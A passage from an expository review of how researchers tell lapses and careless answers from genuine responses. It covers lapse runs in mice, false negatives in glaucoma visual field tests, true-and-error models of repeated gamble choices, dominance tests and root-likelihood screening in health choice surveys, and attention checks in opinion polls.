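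It is unclear how much of this applies to people. Rats have to learn the rules from rewards, whereas a person who has read the instructions has less reason to test whether the other answer is rewarded. But people may also try different answers if they are unsure what the researcher wants.

### Lapses that come in runs

The formula also assumes that the lapse rate stays constant throughout a session. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) found that errors in mice came in long runs. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which the animal is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own rule for how the stimulus affects the choice. They used the sequence of choices to estimate which state the mouse was in on each trial and how often it switched.

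The mice had one engaged state, in which they relied heavily on the stimulus, and several states in which they favoured one side and made many errors. A state typically lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, and mice often switched several times in a session. In a talk of the same title, Ashwood summed up the result as "mice don't lapse". The researchers also found several alternating strategies in data from human participants.

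Suppose a person completes 400 trials and guesses throughout one run of 80, but otherwise makes no mistakes on easy items. Their average lapse rate is 20%. Applying that rate to every answer understates the reliability of the 320 good answers and greatly overstates that of the 80 guesses. Catch trials can locate the bad run only if there are enough of them. If one trial in 25 is a catch trial, about three will fall in the run, and a person who guesses between two options has a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three right. A hidden Markov model also uses the ordinary answers, which provide much more evidence about when the person stopped paying attention.

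Ashwood left open why the disengaged states occur, but suggested in an interview in Medical Xpress' *Study finds that mice can alternate between different perceptual decision-making strategies* (2022) that they might reflect exploration or a limited energy budget for the task. The two rodent studies may therefore describe some of the same behaviour. A later analysis of 123 mice, *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, distinguished two engaged and two disengaged states. Recent choices, rewards and the side of the stimulus helped to predict when the mice would switch states.

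### Missed lights in eye clinics

Eye clinics use catch trials when they test for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve and can cause blind areas in the field of view. In a visual field test, the patient looks at a fixed point and presses a button whenever they see a spot of light. The machine varies the position and brightness of the spots to map how sensitive the eye is in each place. A false positive is a press when the patient hasn't seen a light. A false negative is a failure to respond to a spot that should be easy to see because it is brighter than one the patient has already seen in the same place.

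Clinicians traditionally used both kinds of error to judge whether a patient was reliable. According to *The Influence of Patient Reliability on Visual Field Outcome* (Lee, Zulauf and Caprioli, 1994), clinicians generally agreed that frequent false positives make an eye seem more sensitive than it is. They took frequent false negatives as a sign of inattention.

Bengtsson and Heijl (2000), in *False-Negative Responses in Glaucoma Perimetry*, checked this interpretation by comparing test results from both eyes of 70 patients who had lost part of the visual field in only one eye. The false-negative rate averaged 6.6 percentage points higher in the diseased eye, whereas inattention should have produced about the same rate in both. Even the seven patients with rates of at least 5% in both eyes, who might really have been inattentive, had an average difference of 12.7 points. Tiredness could worsen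 one eye's results if the clinic always tested that eye last, but it would not easily explain why the difference grew with the amount of damage.

Bengtsson and Heijl concluded that false negatives "represent eye rather than patient status". They suggest that sensitivity varies more from moment to moment in a damaged eye, so the patient may see a dim spot and later miss a brighter one in the same place. The psychometric function then has a shallower slope, and the bright spot is no longer near the ceiling. For example, suppose the chance of seeing a spot is logistic(β × gap), where the gap is how far its brightness exceeds the threshold. A healthy eye with β × gap = 6 will miss the spot 0.2% of the time. If damage reduces β to a third of its value, the eye will miss a spot with the same gap 12% of the time, even though the patient is paying full attention.

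A clinic that discarded tests with many false negatives would therefore tend to discard those from the most damaged eyes. Bengtsson and Hoste (2008) say clinicians can ignore false negatives in patients who already have visual field loss, in advice published by the European Glaucoma Society as *Rate of false positive answers is the only reliable reliability parameter*. They recommend a false-positive limit of 15%, which about 95% of healthy people stay below.

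Each catch trial lengthens the test. Olsson, Bengtsson and colleagues (1997), in *An improved method to estimate frequency of false positive answers*, point out that clinics have time for only a few, which makes estimates of the false-positive rate inexact. Later tests estimate the rate from the timing of ordinary button presses, without extra trials. For instance, they can count presses that come too soon after a flash to be a response to it. If the periods when a response is impossible make up a fifth of the test and contain four presses, the rest of the test should contain about 16 more false presses, assuming the patient makes false presses at random times.

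This method uses information from the whole test and has no separate checks that patients could notice and treat differently. But it depends on the assumption about timing, so a patient who picks up the rhythm of the flashes and presses at about the right moment each time will produce false positives that look like genuine responses.

Even an accurate false-positive rate may be a poor guide to whether a result is trustworthy. In Heijl, Patella and colleagues' *False Positive Responses in Standard Automated Perimetry*, 126 patients with confirmed or suspected glaucoma took three versions of the test at each of two visits. False-positive rates were only weakly associated with the test results, except in severe glaucoma. Heijl and colleagues suggest that the recommended limits may need revision, and that other analyses may be better at identifying patients who often press the button without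 seeing a light.

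## Repeated choices between gambles

Researchers who study choices between gambles look for errors by comparing a person's answers with one another. They have no outside answer key, because either the safe gamble or the risky one can be right for a particular person. An experimenter who flashes a light, by contrast, knows that it was there and can count a miss as an error.

### Conflicts between choosing and pricing

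In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students about pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both pay about $3.95 on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

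Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. Yet in the first experiment, 173 students chose the safer bet but asked more for the riskier one in 42.5% of their answers. They did the reverse in only 3.1%.

To test whether unreliable answers could explain this, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote an error model with three unknowns. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safer bet, r the probability of an error in choosing, and s the probability of an error in pricing. A person can choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher in two ways: by preferring the safer bet and making an error in pricing, or by preferring the riskier bet and making an error in choosing. The probability of this conflict is therefore

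p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

Similar formulas give the other three combinations. When Lichtenstein and Slovic solved them for their three experiments, p(1 − p) was between 0.27 and 0.32, but no probability p can make it larger than 0.25. The closest possible value of p is 0.5, at which the two kinds of conflict should be equally common. The two rates were far from equal, so Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the model.

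This result rules out one noise model but not every kind of carelessness. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* considers a person who prices each bet at random between zero and its top prize. If the top prizes are £8 and £32, this person will price the riskier bet higher 87.5% of the time, whichever bet they prefer. Careless pricing can therefore produce conflicts between choices and prices that mostly go in one direction. It is a less plausible explanation for the third experiment, where 14 students priced each bet three times and played for real money, and conflicts in the same direction were still common.

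The experimenters pressed 11 of those students to reconsider their conflicting answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so after learning how someone could exploit the conflict to take their points repeatedly. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. If a mistake is an answer that a person would take back, nine of the 11 made mistakes, though not random ones.

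### The same question twice

Choosing and pricing are different tasks, so a conflict between them may come from the tasks rather than from errors. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum avoids this problem by asking the same question twice in one session, with other questions in between. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) presents his true-and-error model, which assumes that each person truly prefers either gamble A or gamble B throughout the session. The model also assumes that, each time the question appears, they choose the other gamble by mistake with probability e, independently of any error on the other presentation.

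Let p now be the share of people who truly prefer A. People who choose A twice either prefer A and make no errors, or prefer B and make two:

P(AA) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

In the same way, P(BB) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe². A person who gives two different answers has made exactly one error, whichever option they prefer. The error can come first or second, so

reversal rate = 2e(1 − e)

The reversal rate does not depend on p, so researchers can estimate the error rate without knowing who prefers what.

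Suppose 52% of people choose A twice, 16% choose B twice and 32% reverse. Solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.32 gives e = 0.2 or e = 0.8. The model excludes the second solution, under which people would usually choose the option they like less. The share of single answers that favour A is 52% plus half of 32%, or 68%. In the model, this share equals p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, so 0.68 = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). This gives p = 0.8, so 80% of people prefer A although only 68% of answers favour it. Errors push the observed share towards 50% because the larger group has more people who can make them.

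The example also shows that one dissenting answer is weak evidence of a dissenting preference. Of the 32% of single answers that favour B, half come from people who prefer A. Among people who choose B twice, only a fifth prefer A.

If everyone preferred A and every choice of B were an error, the error rate e would be 0.32. About 44% of people would then reverse their choice, and 10% would choose B twice. If nobody made errors, no one would reverse their choice and 32% would choose B twice. The actual figures lie between these extremes, so under the model, some of the disagreement comes from errors and some from differences between people.

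"Error" here covers both lapses and close calls, which repeats alone cannot tell apart.

The model can also mislead if some people are much less stable than others. Suppose 36% of people always choose A, and the other 64% see no difference and toss a coin each time. A quarter of the coin-tossers choose A twice, a quarter choose B twice and half reverse. The totals are again 52%, 16% and 32%, but nobody prefers B. Two presentations cannot distinguish this case from the true-and-error model with one error rate. With four, about 8% of people would choose B every time under that model, compared with 4% in the coin-tossing case.

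### The dispute over independence

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober proposed instead that people change their answers because they have several preference orders in mind and may use a different one for each choice. Their statistical test treats repeated answers to a question as independent draws, so the first answer does not help predict the second.

They were testing transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Their test used only the share of times that a person chose each option. Birnbaum objects that people who answer very differently can have the same shares. One person might rank the options consistently within each of 100 sessions but change the ranking between sessions. Another might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 sessions, and the reverse in the other 34. Both choose A over B and B over C about 66% of the time, and A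 over C about a third of the time. Both pass the test, although the second person's answers violate transitivity in every session.

Birnbaum also reported that answers in Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment were not independent. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, disagreed in *Birnbaum's (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates*. In the experiment, 18 participants saw each pair of gambles 20 times. Cha and colleagues ran an established test of independence on 540 sets of 20 answers and rejected independence in about 3% of them, no more than chance would produce. They also found that no participant failed Birnbaum's tests on all three sets of gambles, even though the experiment mixed the sets together.

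That last finding is awkward for Birnbaum, but the rest of the criticism is weaker. Twenty answers are too few to detect a moderate dependence reliably. In Cha and colleagues' simulations, Birnbaum's tests gave false alarms between 4.2% and 6.4% of the time, against a target of 5%. At that rate, chance would produce about one failure among the 18 participants, so false alarms can't explain why four to six failed each test on each set.

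Cha and colleagues also argued that the true-and-error model assumes independent answers. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, replies that this is true only if everyone has the same fixed preference. Errors can be independent even when answers are not. In the example above, someone who chooses B the first time has a 50% chance of choosing it again, compared with 32% for a person picked at random, because the first answer is evidence of what they prefer. The model is also testable, since it predicts that people will switch from A to B as often as from B to A. Learning during the session could make one switch more common than the other.

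In experiments by Birnbaum and Jeffrey Bahra, some people reversed all 20 of their choices between one block of trials and another. If answers were independent, the chance of this for any two blocks would be at most about one in a million, so these people had evidently changed their preferences or their way of deciding.

The timing of a repeat therefore matters. Birnbaum counts a reversal within a short session as an error but allows for real changes of mind between sessions. A researcher who repeats the question a week later and uses the same formula will count real changes of mind as errors too.

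### One error rate or many

The simplest noise model for gambles assumes the same error rate for every choice. Harless and Camerer used it in 1994, and economists often call it a tremble model, as if people decided correctly but their hand slipped. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, treat it as a special case of the true-and-error model. They point out that people can also misread a gamble, combine its prizes and probabilities badly, or forget what they decided. These errors should be rarer in a choice between $50 and $20 than in a choice between two gambles with different prizes and probabilities. Repeating each item lets researchers estimate a separate error rate for it.

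The error rate may also depend on what a person prefers. For instance, people who like risk may answer more impulsively. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, shows how allowing for this affects the estimated preferences. Suppose 65% of people choose A twice, 15% choose B twice and 20% switch. With one error rate, the estimated share who prefer A is 82%. With separate error rates for people who prefer A and people who prefer B, any share from about 65% to 85% fits the data perfectly. The data still rule out everyone preferring A.

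In their 2002 study, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden added trembles, or lapses, to models in which choices already varied for other reasons. In Braga's review of the evidence, such combinations fitted best, and a constant error rate on its own fitted especially badly.

A single error rate does not fit both ordinary choices between gambles and choices where one gamble is obviously worse (dominated). People commonly reverse 15% to 30% of their ordinary choices when they see them again soon afterwards, which implies an error rate of about 8% to 18% under the true-and-error model. If that rate applied everywhere, people would choose a dominated gamble 8% to 18% of the time, but in most experiments they rarely do. If people chose the dominated gamble 2% of the time, a researcher who applied that rate to ordinary choices would expect only about 4% of them to reverse, rather than 15% to 30%.

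*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) found that a model in which errors are more likely when two gambles are close in value predicted more dominated choices than people made. For example, a 49% chance of £10 is worth almost as much as a 50% chance of £10, so the model predicts frequent errors, but anyone who compares the two numbers can see which is better. A model in which people switch between preference orders predicted no dominated choices, because every reasonable order ranks the 50% chance higher. People did make a few, which trembles can explain.

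Offering people an obviously dominated gamble can therefore help to estimate how often they lapse. People waver much less over such a gamble than over ordinary choices, so their error rate on it is a poor estimate of how often they would change their ordinary choices.

### A worse gamble that most students chose

Some dominated gambles are much harder to spot. Imagine choosing between these two:

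- a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12
- an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12

Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, found that most people chose the dominated gamble in problems of this type. In the pair above, about 70% of college students choose the second gamble. It is worse, as becomes clear when 100 marbles represent the chances and each row compares the same number of marbles:

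| Marbles | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | $96 | $96 |
| 5 | $96 | $90 |
| 5 | $14 | $12 |
| 5 | $12 | $12 |

When experimenters lay out the gambles in this way, the vast majority of people choose the first one.

Birnbaum published the prediction in 1997, before anyone had tested it. In his model, each prize on the list gets a weight equal to its probability raised to the power 0.7, which exaggerates unlikely prizes. Part of the weight then moves from higher prizes to lower ones. With the parameters Birnbaum chose in advance, the first gamble is worth about $46 and the second about $63. The second benefits from having two large prizes on its list, while the first has two small ones. When the list has four rows, as in the table, the values change to about $53 and $51, making the first gamble better.

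Random errors can't explain a 70% majority for the worse gamble. Someone who clicks at random chooses the worse gamble half the time, and in the model with one error rate, errors only move a majority closer to 50%. In *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) gave the same individuals problems of this kind repeatedly. After correcting for random error, they found that most individuals chose dominated gambles systematically.

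These answers are stable, but a different layout of the same prizes reverses the majority choice, so it is hard to call them preferences about money. Birnbaum warns that "true" in his model means systematic rather than correct, and he doesn't assume that people would stand by the choice if someone pointed out the problem. Researchers can repeat items to show that an answer is not a random slip, but to find out whether it is a mistake, they also need to let people reconsider, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did.

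### People who always choose the safe gamble

People can consistently choose a dominated gamble even when the dominance is obvious. In an earlier experiment by Birnbaum, 22 people answered each problem 60 times, and two of them chose the dominated gamble all 60 times. Both were almost perfectly consistent on 720 other trials, so they were evidently not clicking at random.

Birnbaum's 2023 study followed this up with 220 undergraduates. Each gamble had three equally likely prizes, which depended on whether a marble drawn from an urn was red, white or blue. The students saw each ordinary choice four times, twice in each of two blocks. The gambles swapped positions, so anyone who always pressed the same button would contradict themselves every time. Birnbaum analysed another 40 students separately because their answers were too inconsistent. The other 220 still reversed about 16% of ordinary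 choices within a block.

Each block also contained four pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. In one pair, the better gamble paid $10, $9 or $8 depending on the colour, and the worse one paid $8 whatever the colour. The students chose the worse gamble 25% of the time. Of the 220 students, 34 chose it in both blocks and 41 chose it in only one. If these choices had been independent slips, about 14 students would have chosen it in both blocks and 82 in only one. Birnbaum estimated that 18% of students systematically chose the worse gamble and that the random error rate was 10%.

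The results for all four pairs depended heavily on which students were choosing. For 89 of them, the most common pattern in ordinary choices was to take the sure thing:

| Better gamble | Worse gamble | Random error rate, all students | Systematic violations, 89 who favoured sure things | Systematic violations, other 131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $9, $8 | $8, $8, $8 | 10% | 45% | 3% |
| $12, $12, $8 | $10, $10, $7 | 9% | 28% | 3% |
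| $8, $8, $8 | $4, $4, $2 | 4% | 12% | 3% |
| $8, $8, $8 | $5, $5, $2 | 6% | 6% | 2% |

Birnbaum suspects that the experiment taught some students a shortcut. Almost every ordinary trial paired a safer gamble with a riskier one that had a higher average payoff, so a cautious student could just look for the gamble with the smaller range. This rule leads to the worse gamble in the first two pairs and the better one in the last two. Violations were rarer in the last two, though a rate of 12% is still surprising. The explanation remains a conjecture because Birnbaum did not compare this experiment with one that lacked the usual pattern. If it is right, failing one of these items reflects how a student handled the other questions more than whether they were paying attention.

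Repeated choices also helped test transitivity. About 9% of the students' sets of three choices were circular, but after correcting for error, Birnbaum estimated that only 3% reflected a systematic circular pattern. Most of the apparent violations were therefore random errors, whereas most violations in the first two dominance pairs remained after the correction.

Among the students who favoured sure things, the estimated violation rate for the first two dominance pairs averaged 38%, and rose to between 42% and 51% when Birnbaum kept only the more consistent students. Excluding everyone who chose a dominated gamble would have removed some of the most consistent people in the study.

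## Dominated options in health preference surveys

Health economists run surveys in which patients or members of the public choose between hypothetical treatments, and many exclude people who choose a dominated option, meaning one that is plainly worse than the alternative. Birnbaum's results with gambles suggest that this could remove people who answer very consistently.

Economists call this kind of survey a discrete choice experiment. Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026), in *Guidance or Misdirection?*, used one in which 626 people with heart failure chose between two implantable devices and no device. A typical question might look like this:

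| | Device A | Device B | No device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | An extra year with milder symptoms | An extra year before symptoms become severe | None |
| Risk of death within 30 days | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Risk of a complication needing two days in hospital | 5% | 15% | 0% |

No option is best on every feature, so patients have to decide how much risk a benefit is worth. Each patient answered eight such questions. Researchers use all the answers to estimate how much each feature adds to or subtracts from an option's value. They usually use the logistic noise model without lapses. They can't separate the value gap from β using choices alone, so they set β to 1 and measure value in units of the noise. A gap of 1 then means that people choose the better option 73% of the time.

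A dominance test is a question with a dominated option. For example, two devices might offer the same extra year, but one carries a 2% risk of death and the other 10%. Someone who chooses the riskier device may have misunderstood the question or stopped reading. They may also see an advantage in it that the researcher didn't intend.

### How researchers treat a failure

Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, reviewed 112 studies published in 2015 and found 28 with a dominance test. Researchers mentioned checking understanding as a reason for the test in eight of these studies, attention in four and rationality in three. In all but one survey, between 0% and 10% of respondents chose the dominated option. The remaining survey reported 21%, which is misleading because neither option in its test was actually dominant.

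In 46% of the 28 studies, researchers excluded people for failing this test, either alone or in combination with other tests. Researchers compared results with and without those people in ten studies, and excluding them made no material difference in any. This is somewhat reassuring about the published results, but it also means that the exclusions achieved little.

Researchers interpret the choice of a dominated option differently. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* (2012), 3% to 8% of the students in each profession chose a dominated job. The researchers kept these students because their choices might reflect "legitimate decision rules". *Informing a target product profile for rapid tests* (2023) classified healthcare workers as "rational" or "non-rational" by their answer to one question with a dominated option. In the pilot for *Incentivizing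 Rural Work Preferences Among Specialist Physicians* (2024), 12 of 42 participants failed such a question, and the researchers apparently counted them as inattentive.

### Failures that the choice model predicts

A noise model implies that some attentive people will choose the dominated option. At a value gap of 3, the expected failure rate is about 4.7% even if nobody lapses, or about 24 people in a survey of 500. Excluding them all as careless is inconsistent with using the same model to interpret the ordinary answers, because the model predicts these errors from attentive people.

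Tervonen and colleagues compared predicted and observed failure rates on dominance tests for 14 choice sets. (They report 15 in their abstract, but one of the 15 surveys in their supplement has no observed failure rate.) They used the values estimated in each study to calculate the gap between the test's two options, then converted that gap into an expected failure rate. Fewer people failed than predicted in seven sets, more failed in two, and the rates did not differ detectably in the other five.

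These are some of the results:

| Subject of the survey | Observed failures | Predicted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing before epilepsy treatment | 6.1% | 49.4% |
| Fair allocation of health care | 5.0% | 36.6% |
| Drugs for type 2 diabetes | 4.3% | 25.8% |
| End-of-life care | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Breast cancer treatment | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| Meningitis B vaccine (smaller of two surveys) | 0.7% | 0.1% or less |

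Only the bottom two surveys in the table had more failures than predicted, and they offer little evidence of widespread inattention. In the breast cancer survey, nine people failed, while the model predicted about five. In the vaccine survey, three of 449 people failed, while the model predicted fewer than one.

When the model predicts more failures than respondents make, the result is harder to interpret. As with gambles, one likely reason for the mismatch is that the model's error rate is estimated from difficult trade-offs, which people don't have to make to spot a dominated option.

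Differences between people can also inflate the predicted error rate. Suppose some patients care mostly about pain and others mostly about mobility. A model with one set of values for everyone treats much of their disagreement as noise, which shrinks the estimated differences in value between treatments. It then predicts frequent errors even when one treatment is better for both pain and mobility, a choice on which all the patients would agree.

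Sometimes the model is uninformative. The epilepsy survey had 82 participants, and its value estimates were so weak that the model predicted failure rates of 49% to 50% for any dominance test. The observed failure rate was low, which shows that participants did better than chance but doesn't show much else about how attentive they were.

Researchers can't compare raw failure rates between surveys, because the predicted rate depends on which dominated option is used. In the end-of-life survey, it could have been anywhere from 0.5% to 49.8%. A 4% failure rate would be worryingly high if the predicted rate were 0.5%, but remarkably low if it were 49.8%.

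Tervonen and colleagues recommend comparing observed and expected failures on a dominance test to judge a survey's design, and advise against excluding people simply because they fail it.

### Deletion and the researcher's preferences

In *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, Lancsar and Louviere (2006) argued that some answers researchers call irrational express valid preferences. Deleting them can bias the sample and leaves less data for estimating the values. Lancsar and Louviere accepted that some answers may really be irrational, but thought models with a random component might account for those too.

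One paper's title asks whether researchers who delete answers are "investigating or imposing preferences". An option is dominated only if the researcher has ranked the levels of each feature correctly for the respondent. Suppose 10% of respondents think an expensive medical test is probably better, and choose it over a cheaper test with the same listed features. If the researcher deletes these people, everyone left will prefer to pay less. The survey then seems to confirm an assumption that the researcher used to select the sample.

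Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, asked participants to think aloud as they answered a discrete choice experiment about medical tests, and compared what they said with the results of standard rationality checks. Some participants failed these checks even though the reasons they gave made sense. Participants often assumed things the question didn't state, such as that a higher cost meant higher quality. They were trying to answer the question, unlike people who fail attention checks on purpose.

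Healthcare Economist's *Think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009) quotes some of the participants. One described the link between price and quality as "pay cheap, pay dear". Another, who was unemployed and couldn't afford £48, said that cost gradually stopped mattering as the questions went on. If the options in a dominance test differed only in price, this person might choose either one, even after reading both carefully.

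Ryan and colleagues also interviewed people who seemed to decide on one feature alone. Researchers often see this as a shortcut, but these participants said the feature mattered a great deal to them. People can invent a sensible explanation for a careless choice, so spoken reasons are imperfect evidence, but the study supports Lancsar and Louviere's main point that a failed test does not establish that the answer was a mistake.

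Keeping these answers, however, can inflate estimates of how much people would pay for a better service. Researchers often use such surveys to make these estimates, dividing the value of an improvement by the value people place on money. If some respondents treat a high price as a sign of quality, they will seem less bothered by paying, and the estimate will be too high. Their preference is genuine, but they are comparing tests they believe differ in quality, while the researcher wanted to know about tests that differed only in price. It would be better to tell respondents that the quality is the same than to delete those who assumed otherwise.

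MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, asked people about their unexpected answers during the survey. Of 201 respondents, 34 failed at least one internal-validity test; these tests include dominance tests and other checks of consistency and trade-offs. Between 38% and 42% of those who failed gave reasons other than inattention or a shortcut. The numbers are small, but deleting all 34 people would probably have removed a dozen or so who had a considered reason for their answer.

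By the same figures, more than half of the failures did involve inattention or shortcuts, and ignoring these can distort the results. When MacDonald and colleagues used a model that separated people who consistently chose on one feature from the rest, two of the estimated values changed significantly. They recommend treating a failure as an unexpected response and investigating it further. However, follow-up questions make the survey longer, and people may be unable to explain their shortcuts.

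### Patients who chose a device with no benefit

Genie and colleagues' heart failure survey had a much higher failure rate on its dominance test, which came during training, before the main questions. Both devices in the test carried risks and offered no benefit, so no device was clearly the better option. Yet 340 of the 626 patients (54%) chose a device.

Random clicking can't explain most of the failures. Someone who clicks at random among three options will choose one of the two devices two-thirds of the time, so a 54% failure rate would require a lapse rate of about 81%. But according to the fitted model, patients who failed the test and received no feedback chose "no device" in only about 10% of the main questions. Random clicking would produce that choice a third of the time, so even if all of those choices were random, these patients' lapse rate on the main questions was at most about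 29%.

The patients who failed also made sensible trade-offs in the main questions. In the model, an extra year with milder symptoms had a value of 0.72. Risks of death of 2%, 5%, 10% and 15% subtracted 0.23, 0.61, 1.20 and 1.35, so the extra year made up for a 5% risk but not a 10% risk. Excluding everyone who failed would have discarded more than half of the sample, along with this evidence about how these patients weighed benefits against risks.

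It is less clear whether the patients would stand by their choice of a useless device. Before the survey, the researchers tried out the questions in six interviews. Three people chose a device in the dominance test but, when asked about it, said they had made a mistake and would switch. In the survey itself, 340 patients failed the test, and the researchers randomly assigned half of them to see a message saying that the device would not improve their daily activities but carried a risk of death or complications. Those patients could then answer again, and 71% still chose a device.

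The 29% who took back their choice had made a mistake. The 71% who chose a device again are weaker evidence of attention than they seem, because people clicking at random would do so 67% of the time. The sensible trade-offs in the main questions are better evidence that most patients were paying attention. Genie and colleagues suggest that patients may have assumed the devices had unlisted benefits, or preferred doing something to doing nothing. This is a guess, because they did not ask patients for their reasons. The interviewees may also have changed their minds more readily because someone was questioning them in person.

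The message also affected later answers. Of those who saw it, 73% chose "no device" at least once in the main questions, compared with 58% of those who did not. The researchers had expected the message to make choices more consistent, but the fitted β was about a quarter lower, meaning that features had less influence on choices and chance had more. Part of this drop could be disagreement rather than noise, because if only some patients reacted by rejecting devices, a model with one set of values for all patients would treat the new differences between them as randomness.

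Genie and colleagues therefore also fitted a model that divided patients into three groups. Consistency did not change detectably in the largest group (63% of patients), fell sharply in the second (21%) and rose in the third (16%). This model has 99 parameters for 340 people, so the details are tentative. But the overall shift towards "no device" came from a randomised comparison, and it means that correcting people after a dominance test may change the preferences the survey is supposed to measure.

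### Screening with one question or with all of them

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of careless respondents it catches, and its specificity is the share of careful respondents it lets through. A dominance test with two options has a sensitivity of only 50% for people who click at random, because half of them choose the better option by luck.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents click at random, the other 900 answer carefully, and the dominance test has a value gap of 3. The test catches 50 of the random clickers and wrongly flags about 43 careful respondents. Excluding anyone who fails either of two such tests would catch 75 random clickers but also exclude about 83 careful respondents. With a gap of 6, a single test wrongly flags only about two careful respondents but still misses half of the random clickers.

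Repeated items have similar weaknesses. Someone who clicks at random between two options will give the same answer twice half the time, and someone who always clicks on the left will pass if the options stay in the same place. Careful people often fail because the options seem close to them. In *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, which covered 55 datasets, people failed repeated items more often than any other kind of test. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* points out that a changed answer is consistent with the theory behind these surveys, which includes a random component.

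In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022) evaluated both tests in four new surveys. How well the tests performed depended on the kind of careless answering, the number of options per question and the number of tests. Jonker and colleagues concluded that both are unreliable for screening and "costly in terms of statistical power". A question with an obvious answer takes the place of an ordinary question that could have measured trade-offs.

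In all but one scenario, both tests did considerably worse than a method that needs no extra questions. This method uses root likelihood, which measures how well a person's choices fit the values that the model has estimated for them. *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* explains the calculation. For each question, the researcher takes the probability that the model gave to the option the person actually chose. The root likelihood is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

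RLH = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the probabilities for four choices are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.454 and the root likelihood is 0.82. A perfect fit would give 1. With two options per choice and no information about what the person values, each probability and the root likelihood would be 0.5.

Random clickers usually score above 0.5 in practice, because the model estimates their values from the same answers and finds chance patterns in them. Researchers therefore need a higher cutoff. *False Positives in the Test for Identifying Random Respondents* (2020), from the survey software company Sawtooth Software, describes how to find one by simulation. The researcher creates artificial respondents who answer the survey at random, fits the same model to their answers, and sets the cutoff above the scores of 95% of them. Sawtooth Software elsewhere cites a recommendation to simulate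 about 1,000 respondents. Real respondents who score below the cutoff look no more consistent than random clickers.

This method can work better because it uses every answer instead of one or two. It also doesn't require the researcher to decide which option is best. Someone who always takes a high price as a sign of quality can have a high root likelihood, since the model can fit a preference for expensive options. A person who consistently chooses dominated gambles can also have a high root likelihood.

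The method misclassifies close calls as carelessness. Suppose someone reads every question carefully but finds all the options nearly equal, and chooses the slightly better one 60% of the time. Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, the person's root likelihood will be about 0.51, barely above chance. A cutoff set to catch 95% of random clickers doesn't limit how many of these careful people it also removes. The test may also have had a small advantage in Jonker and colleagues' comparison, because their benchmark for people's preferences came from a choice model too.

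### Estimating random answers without deleting people

Researchers can also build careless answering into the choice model. *Fitting garbage class mixed logit models in Stata* (Jonker, 2024) describes a model in which each respondent has some probability of belonging to a "garbage class" that answers at random. This resembles a lapse rate, except that the model assumes some people always answer at random and the rest never do.

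Jonker demonstrated this with a survey of 750 people, who each made 13 choices between two medical tests that differed in speed, convenience and reliability. He first fitted a standard model, which lets preferences vary between people but has no garbage class for those who answer at random. Under this model, about 14% of people appeared to prefer a slower test and about 14% a less reliable one. Adding a garbage class reduced these figures to about 3% and 5%, so most of the people who seemed to prefer worse tests had apparently been clicking at random.

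The model estimated that about 34% of the sample belonged to the garbage class, well above the 10% to 25% of poor-quality respondents that Jonker considers common in commercial surveys. The estimate depends partly on the probability of random answering that the researcher assumes for each respondent in advance. With the default of 50%, 242 people were more likely than not to be in the garbage class. When Jonker lowered it to 20%, the number fell to 204. For the 38 or so people whose classification changed, 13 answers were too few to show whether they were clicking at random or had weak preferences.

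## Attention checks and bogus questions in opinion surveys

Opinion pollsters can rarely use dominated options, because no opinion is plainly worse than another. Instead they use attention checks, which come in three main designs.

An instructional manipulation check looks like an ordinary question, but its text tells people to answer in an unusual way. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced the design with a page that seemed to ask which sports people play, but whose instructions told them to ignore the list and click on the title.

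An instructed-response item gives a short, open instruction. Rettig and Blom (2024) give the example "If you read this, check 'completely disagree'".

A bogus item is a claim that no thoughtful person should accept, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Pollsters sometimes call these items trap questions.

### The 2009 experiments

Oppenheimer and colleagues first tried a paper version of their check on three groups of students. The failure rate was 17.5% among 336 students who were considering a psychology degree and so had a reason to take the task seriously. It was 28.7% among 87 students without that motivation, and 14.0% among 57 similar students who worked under supervision.

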